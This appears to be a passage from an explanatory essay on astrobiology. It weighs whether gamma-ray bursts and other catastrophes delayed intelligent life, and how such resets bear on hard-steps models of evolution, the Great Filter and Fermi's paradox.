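They exclude everything before about 540 Myr ago, because there was little ozone to lose and most life was under water or underground. Our ancestors stayed in the water until 375 to 350 Myr ago. Between 300 and 250 Myr ago they became active mainly at night, and remained so until around the time the dinosaurs died out. This leaves two periods of exposure to daylight, one soon after vertebrates reached land and one since the dinosaurs, which together last between 100 and 200 Myr.

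Sade and colleagues estimate that if a burst had wiped out every species active by day in one of these periods, evolution would have needed about 100 Myr to return to the same stage. Bursts could therefore stall the evolution of intelligence on land only if they came more often than every 100 to 200 Myr. From the results of Piran and Jimenez, they derive a rate at the Earth's position equivalent to one burst every 570 Myr. Adding Finke and Razzaque's detailed estimate would shorten the average gap to about 270 Myr, which is still too long. Adding Finke and Razzaque's simpler estimate instead would shorten it to about 85 Myr, so bursts could stall evolution on land if the narrow-jet population exists and is that active.

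Bursts may have been more frequent in the past. If the rate fell as quickly as Annis assumed, one every 570 Myr today implies about one every 95 Myr when the Earth formed. Bursts that frequent would hold back land animals, but none existed yet. By the time animals reached land, the average gap would have been nearly 500 Myr. Stars are closer together and bursts more common in the inner Galaxy, but the Earth is about 28,000 light years from the centre, and the zone of moderate or high risk ends at 18,000 light years even on the more cautious estimate by Sade and colleagues.

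The recovery time is the weakest part of their case. They infer it from how quickly life diversified after past extinctions, and leave open whether nocturnal animals would have survived the collapse of the food chain. *Can life survive Gamma-Ray Bursts in the high-redshift universe?* (2015) suggests that life might tolerate a lethal burst about every 50 Myr, since humans evolved within about 65 Myr of the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. If so, bursts would have to occur more often than that to stall evolution.

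### Catastrophes that observers cannot find in their past

A defender of the 2009 proposal could reply that Earth's history is a biased sample. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who estimate risks from past events systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would destroy observers or prevent them from existing. The philosopher Teruji Thomas writes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that we could not find an event in our past that permanently wiped out life on Earth, because we would not be here to find it.

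If something sterilised each planet once per Gyr on average, only about 1% of planets would go 4.5 Gyr without it. But any observers who took that long to evolve would live on one of those planets and find an unbroken history of life. An unbroken history on Earth is therefore poor evidence that sterilisation is rare elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to the method of Sade and colleagues. We descend from animals that happened to avoid daylight for much of their history, but the ancestors of intelligent life on another planet might have been active by day throughout. At the Earth's distance from the galactic centre, such a lineage would have had a roughly even chance of being hit in 375 Myr.

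But the reply doesn't affect the astronomical estimates of low sterilisation rates, which are based on burst rates and the energy needed to boil an ocean. Astronomers work out burst rates from explosions in distant galaxies, which they would see whether or not a burst had ever hit the Earth.

Catastrophes that we could not have survived cannot explain our late arrival either. If repeated sterilisation of Earth had held us back and intelligence normally took only 200 Myr to evolve, life here should have begun a few hundred million years ago. Instead, all known life shares an ancestor that lived billions of years ago, so nothing has sterilised the planet since. A lesser reset, such as the loss of an early line of complex cells, could have happened without leaving a trace. Mills and colleagues think that some fossils usually classed as early eukaryotes may belong to separate lines that died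 out. This would allow for such resets, but there is no evidence that they happened or that bursts caused them.

### Delays from the Earth's own environment

Ćirković and colleagues also pointed to a possible reset with no astronomical cause. During the "Snowball Earth" glaciations, ice spread close to the equator, and they suggest that life may have survived only around undersea volcanoes and hot springs. Similar glaciations on other planets might return evolution to the stage before life. On Earth, algae and other eukaryotes survived, and Watson discusses a proposal that the ice even helped animals to evolve. The ice would have split life into small, isolated populations, in which cells that cooperated were less likely to lose out to cells that exploited them.

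Mills and colleagues offer a source of delay that requires no resets. They propose that there were no hard steps, and that each major transition happened reasonably soon after the environment allowed it. Against Carter, they argue that a geologist can easily think of reasons for a great delay. Their main example is oxygen. The air contained almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of the Earth's history, then an intermediate amount until about 400 Myr ago, when oxygen settled near today's level.

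The first eukaryotes needed an estimated 0.001% to 0.4% of today's oxygen level, so there was probably too little oxygen for them during the first 52% of the Earth's history. Humans need more than half of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs nearly 90%. The air has reliably held that much for only the last 9% of the Earth's history. If oxygen was the main constraint, intelligence took about 400 Myr to evolve once conditions allowed it, which is short compared with the Earth's habitable lifetime.

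Transitions such as the origin of eukaryotes each seem to have happened only once, so many biologists think they were improbable. Mills and colleagues answer that other lineages may have made the same transition and died out, or that the first species to succeed may have prevented others from doing so. For example, the ancestors of plants and algae acquired photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than 1 Gyr ago, and this looked like a unique event until biologists found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 Myr ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, we would probably never have learned of them.

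This makes a short t_b possible but doesn't show that t_b was short, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. A rise in oxygen can explain why animals did not appear earlier, but it doesn't show that they were likely to appear once there was enough. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for simple animals hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils. The argument also assumes that the rise in oxygen was itself likely. Oxygen may have been bound to accumulate once bacteria evolved oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, but that innovation could have been a hard step. If the later environmental changes were improbable, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological.

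Watson combines environmental delays with hard steps. Bacteria may have been releasing oxygen about 0.5 Gyr before it built up in the air, and eukaryotes appeared more than 1 Gyr before the changes that led to large animals. Watson treats these as periods in which the next hard step could not yet happen. If they add up to Δ, the expected date of the last of n steps becomes

(nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

in place of nT/(n + 1). With T at 5.7 Gyr and humans appearing after 80% of it, the original formula gives four hard steps. A total delay of 1.5 Gyr reduces this to 2.7, so Watson favours two or three. The longer habitable lifetimes in the newest climate models, 6.1 to 6.4 Gyr, would reduce it further, to between 1.6 and 1.9. Watson's preferred steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, the origin of eukaryotes, and the emergence of humans.

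Observations of planets around other stars could help decide between the two accounts. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers may find inhabited planets with almost no oxygen in their air, like the early Earth, but Watson predicts that they will almost certainly not find one with air like ours. If there are no hard steps, most planets where life begins should eventually build up oxygen, provided they stay habitable long enough. Finding oxygen together with methane would be much stronger evidence against Watson's view than finding oxygen alone, which can form without life. The two gases react with each other, so something must keep replacing them. The test is less useful for judging whether gamma-ray bursts delayed intelligence, because the bursts would leave oxygen-producing microbes alive in the water.

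Neither oxygen buildup nor hard steps would make intelligence appear on different planets at the same time. The timing of oxygen buildup depends on when each planet formed and on its rocks, volcanoes and microbes, while hard steps happen at random. If the Earth's pace is typical, a similar planet that formed 2 Gyr earlier could have supported land animals 2 Gyr before the Earth could. Intelligence could still be common, but it would appear at widely different times, without the sudden rise across the Galaxy that Annis predicted.

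## How resets change hard-steps models and the Great Filter

If catastrophes struck as often as the 2009 proposal needs, they could explain why intelligence arrived late on a planet where evolution works quickly. But they would not make intelligence common, because a planet that keeps losing its progress is less likely to produce intelligence than one left undisturbed. How much less likely depends on how many steps intelligence needs and how hard they are.

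### The cost of starting again

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, compares evolution to someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. If somebody relocked all of them every six minutes, the picker would have to open all five within a single six-minute period, which is far less likely. With only one lock, relocking would make no difference, because there is no progress to undo until the lock opens.

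The standard hard-steps formula gives the size of this effect. (The calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published model.) The chance of completing n hard steps within the habitable lifetime T is close to CT^n, where C depends on how hard the steps are. Divide T into k equal windows, with a reset to the stage before life at the end of each. The chance of success in one window is C(T/k)^n. Since these chances are small, the total for all k windows is

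k × C(T/k)^n = k^(1−n) × CT^n

With n hard steps and k windows, the resets therefore multiply the original chance of intelligence by k^(1−n). For a single hard step, this factor is 1. For five hard steps and ten windows, it is 10^−4, so intelligence becomes ten thousand times rarer.

Resets also make completion less likely when the steps are fast. If five steps take an average of T/10 each, 97% of undisturbed planets complete them within T. If resets divide T into ten equal windows, only about 4% of planets complete all five steps within a single window. Resets at random intervals lower the odds less, because some gaps are much longer than average.

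| Resets to the stage before life | One hard step, relative chance | Five hard steps, relative chance | Five fast steps, chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 97% |
| At the end of each of ten equal windows | 1 | 1/10,000 | 4% |
| At random, every T/10 on average | 1 | about 1/140 | about 25% |

Milder resets have a smaller effect. If each reset returns evolution only to the stage reached after the third of five hard steps, splitting the available time into ten equal windows reduces the chance of completing all five to about 23% of what it would be without resets. Gamma-ray bursts might act more like this, since they spare life in deep water.

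Resets do not make intelligence common if the steps leading to it are hard. Neocatastrophism works only if those steps are fast, and the existence of catastrophes is not evidence that they were.

### Catastrophes in a hard-steps model

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, worked out what a successful planet's history would look like if catastrophes could undo evolutionary steps. Their model is a Markov chain, in which a planet moves among several stages and its chance of each move depends only on its present stage. Evolution moves it forward one stage at a time, and catastrophes move it back.

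To allow for the observation selection effect, they consider only histories that reach intelligence within the habitable lifetime. The probability that such a history is at stage i at time t is

P(at stage i at time t) × P(from stage i to intelligence in the remaining T − t) / P(intelligence within T)

They give each hard step an expected waiting time of 1,000 habitable lifetimes. Without catastrophes, this reproduces Carter's evenly spaced steps.

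Catastrophes change the spacing between hard steps. In one version of the model, there are six hard steps, and a catastrophe during the first two returns the planet to the stage before life. If catastrophes come 100 times per habitable lifetime, the first two steps happen at almost the same time as the third, and the history looks as though it had only four hard steps. On a planet that completed all six, the vulnerable steps had to fit between two catastrophes, so they look quick however improbable they were.

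In another version, complex life is more vulnerable than simple life, and the catastrophe rate triples at each of the last stages. For example, a catastrophe that killed every large-brained animal might spare other land vertebrates, and one that killed all land vertebrates might spare other complex life. The intervals between successive steps then shrink, which Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest could explain why so much complexity appeared in the past 500 Myr. The Earth need not have suffered any of these catastrophes for its history to show this acceleration, because planets that moved slowly through the dangerous stages rarely produced observers.

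Resets weaken even spacing as a test for hard steps. Watson argued in 2008 that the first three major transitions, which produced replicating molecules, chromosomes and the genetic code, came too close together for more than one of them to be hard. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall find that all three could have been hard if life could not survive catastrophes until it had completed them. Estimates of the number of hard steps based on Earth's timetable may therefore be too low, and more hard steps would make intelligence rarer.

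Catastrophes can help when evolution has reached a dead end. For example, an established form of life may occupy a niche and keep out a newcomer with more potential until a catastrophe clears the niche. Hanson points out that brains in mammals and birds grew fairly steadily relative to body size after a mass extinction removed the dinosaurs. If catastrophes cleared dead ends more often than they destroyed useful progress, they would make intelligence more likely and hasten it. Neocatastrophism gives them the opposite role, of delaying intelligence.

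### Do declining catastrophes fit Earth's history?

To test neocatastrophism, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall let the catastrophe rate fall exponentially from 100 per habitable lifetime, with time constants of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 lifetime. If the habitable lifetime is 5.5 Gyr, catastrophes initially occur every 55 Myr on average, and the slowest decline is close to the one in the 2009 simulation. In their model, intelligence requires five steps, and each catastrophe returns evolution to the stage reached after the second step.

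When all five steps are hard and the catastrophe rate falls at the middle speed, the last three steps cluster near the end of the habitable lifetime. When the steps are fast, averaging T/10 each, the first two happen early because catastrophes cannot undo them. The last three are delayed, but their timing varies more than when the steps are hard. Some planets complete all three between two catastrophes, even while these are still frequent.

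Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall raise two objections. First, life in the oceans also evolved slowly. Eukaryotes took well over a billion years to appear, and another billion years passed before the complex animals of the Cambrian explosion. Gamma-ray bursts mainly harm life on land and in shallow water, so they explain neither delay. Second, if catastrophes had been the main obstacle, the fossil record should show early land vertebrates repeatedly dying out, or brains growing and then disappearing. Instead, vertebrates reached land late, and some animals have had bodies large enough for a human-sized brain for hundreds of millions of years.

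This is a good objection to gamma-ray bursts, but Ćirković and colleagues also listed impacts and global glaciations, which could reach life in the sea. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's test with fast steps does not cover catastrophes that severe, because it treats the first two steps as invulnerable. Even so, there is no evidence that such catastrophes held back eukaryotes for more than 1 Gyr. Glaciations that began separately on each planet would also not synchronise the Galaxy.

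A slow rise in oxygen could account for the delays in the oceans. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall acknowledge that their model leaves out such delays. But if oxygen held back complex life until about 400 Myr ago, there is little delay left for catastrophes to explain.

Their second objection is that the wide range of arrival times undermines the claim that civilisations are appearing together. They expect intelligence to arise on some planets hundreds of millions of years before it does on others, so a good share of civilisations should be that much older than ours.

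The size of this spread depends partly on their inputs. Five steps averaging T/10 each take half the habitable lifetime, so t_b is not much shorter than T. They also treat every step as a random wait, whereas Annis assumed that evolution needs a fixed 200 Myr after each burst. If bursts come every 20 Myr on average, a planet that needs exactly 200 Myr without one will wait about 440 Gyr on average. If it instead needs two random steps averaging 100 Myr each, and each burst returns evolution to the stage before the first, the average wait is about 0.7 Gyr, because the second step sometimes follows quickly after the first.

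Frequent bursts can therefore suppress intelligence for billions of years only if the time it takes to evolve after a reset is close to fixed rather than largely random. This could be roughly true if intelligence requires very many small steps, since their random delays would tend to average out. But the time would also have to be nearly the same on every planet, and in the 2009 simulation it varies too much. About 10,000 of the million planets have a t_b between 100 and 120 Myr, and a gap between bursts long enough for all of them is more likely than not to begin within the first 2 Gyr. These planets would then have civilisations roughly 10 Gyr older than ours.

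Ćirković and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either objection.

### Where the Great Filter lies

Hanson introduced the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it very unlikely that a lifeless planet leads to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Life on Earth tends to fill every niche it can reach, so Hanson expects at least some advanced civilisations to settle other stars and change them in ways we could see. But we see no sign of this among the billion trillion stars in the observable universe, so at least one step on the way to such a civilisation must be very improbable.

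Hanson lists nine:

1. a suitable star system
2. a molecule that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple cells
4. complex cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. a civilisation like ours
9. expansion through space

We have completed the first eight, so the easier they were, the worse our prospects for the ninth. This is why Hanson regards evidence of extraterrestrial life as bad news. Mills and colleagues give the example of ancient life on Mars, which would suggest that the early steps were easy and that more of the filter lies ahead. (If the life had travelled between Mars and Earth, it would tell us much less.)

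If Carter is right and the steps were hard enough, most of the filter is behind us. Hanson leans towards this view. In one of his examples, the whole filter is about nine hard steps averaging 30 Gyr each, plus a 1% chance that a star is suitable and a 1% chance that a civilisation like ours avoids destroying itself. Adding resets to these hard steps would enlarge the part of the filter behind us.

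Refuting Carter's argument would remove one reason for placing the filter in the past, and so make a filter ahead of us more likely. It would not show that the filter is ahead, because the origin of life or some other past step could still be extremely improbable. A future filter also would not have to be a disaster. It could be, for example, that interstellar travel is much harder than it looks. But if intelligence has been common for billions of years, something must nearly always stop it from spreading.

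Neocatastrophism offers a third possibility, in which the filter is in the past but has weakened as catastrophes became rarer. Intelligence could then be common without that implying we are doomed.

In *Astrobiological Phase Transition*, Ćirković and Vukotić (2008) develop Annis's phase transition into an explanation of Fermi's paradox. They place us within the transition and expect one or several large civilisations to fill the Galaxy within about 100 Myr. They argue that we should not be surprised to live during the transition, because no observers like us existed before it, and observers after it will not wonder why the Galaxy is empty.

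The theory makes testable predictions. Simple life should be widespread, the risk of extinction on Earth should have fallen over time, and astronomers should never find traces of a civilisation much older than ours. Ćirković and Vukotić expect any societies we discover to be similar in age to ours, and they describe this as incompatible with a broad distribution of ages.

### Could everyone have arrived at nearly the same time?

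The absence of older civilisations is the hardest prediction to establish. Mills and colleagues estimate that slow ships would take around 100 Myr to cross the Galaxy, and Ćirković and Vukotić use a range of 1 to 100 Myr for settling it. If civilisations usually spread, the first must have appeared no more than about 100 Myr before us, or it would already be here.

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations arise in the Galaxy and that their dates of origin follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 300 Myr. The first would typically appear nearly 1 Gyr before the average date. If our own date is average, about 370 civilisations would have arisen more than 100 Myr before us. For the first to appear only 100 Myr before the average, the standard deviation would have to be about 30 Myr. Spreads of hundreds of millions of years, like those that Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall expect, are far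 too wide for that.

The first civilisation could also be alone for a long time. *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence* (Hair 2011) simulated the gaps between early arrivals. According to *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan 2011), Hair found that the first civilisation might be alone for up to 300 Myr. Forgan repeated the simulation 10,000 times for 10,000 civilisations with a standard deviation of 1.5 Gyr, and the longest gap was about 2 Gyr. Both simulations assume a spread of arrival times, so they give no reason to expect a wide one.

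Ćirković and Vukotić's simulation does not establish a narrow spread in the dates at which intelligence appears. It gives planets realistic ages, and on the estimate they use, half of all Earth-like planets are at least 1.8 Gyr older than the Earth. It draws t_b from between 0.1 and 100 Gyr, with every tenfold range equally likely, so two-thirds of planets get a value below 10 Gyr. When resets are severe, few planets take much longer than the Earth did to produce intelligence, and Ćirković and Vukotić conclude that this removes the paradox. But they measure the time from a planet's formation to its first intelligent life, so a planet that formed 9 Gyr ago and took 3 Gyr would have produced intelligence 6 Gyr before us.

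A defender could appeal to the selection effect again. If the first civilisation to spread takes over every habitable planet, later ones never get the chance to evolve, and anyone who sees an empty Galaxy must be an early arrival. Catastrophes would still explain why the first arrivals came now instead of billions of years ago. But we would no longer be typical. In the example with 1,000 civilisations, we would expect only about three to appear within 100 Myr of the first, counting the first itself. This defence therefore gives up the attractive picture of a Galaxy with many civilisations at our stage.

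Distance makes it even harder for civilisations to appear at nearly the same time. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) considers this unlikely across the Galaxy unless something synchronises them. Forgan doubts that gamma-ray bursts could do so, because they sterilise planets over a few thousand parsecs at most (a thousand parsecs is about 3,260 light years), while the habitable zone in the model is 20,000 parsecs across.

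Bursts might instead delay the spread of civilisations that already exist. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) compares the time between bursts with the roughly 100 Myr needed to settle the Galaxy, and suggests that bursts could sterilise large regions too often for widespread settlement. This would allow a wider range of arrival dates. But a civilisation able to travel between stars could probably protect itself from a temporary loss of ozone, and Ćirković and colleagues themselves assume that spacefaring species can become immune to such catastrophes.

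Hanson stresses that even if life arose only once per galaxy, we would also need to explain why nobody had reached us from another galaxy. Ćirković and Vukotić reply that similar spiral galaxies should become safer at roughly the same time as ours. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, modelled civilisations that spread between galaxies at 10% to 90% of the speed of light, with and without galaxy-wide extinctions. Even unrealistically severe catastrophes had only a modest effect on the results. In nearly all of the 81 scenarios, the nearest visible galaxy-spanning civilisation would be at least about 250 million light years away, which implies that such civilisations are rare whether or not catastrophes delayed them.
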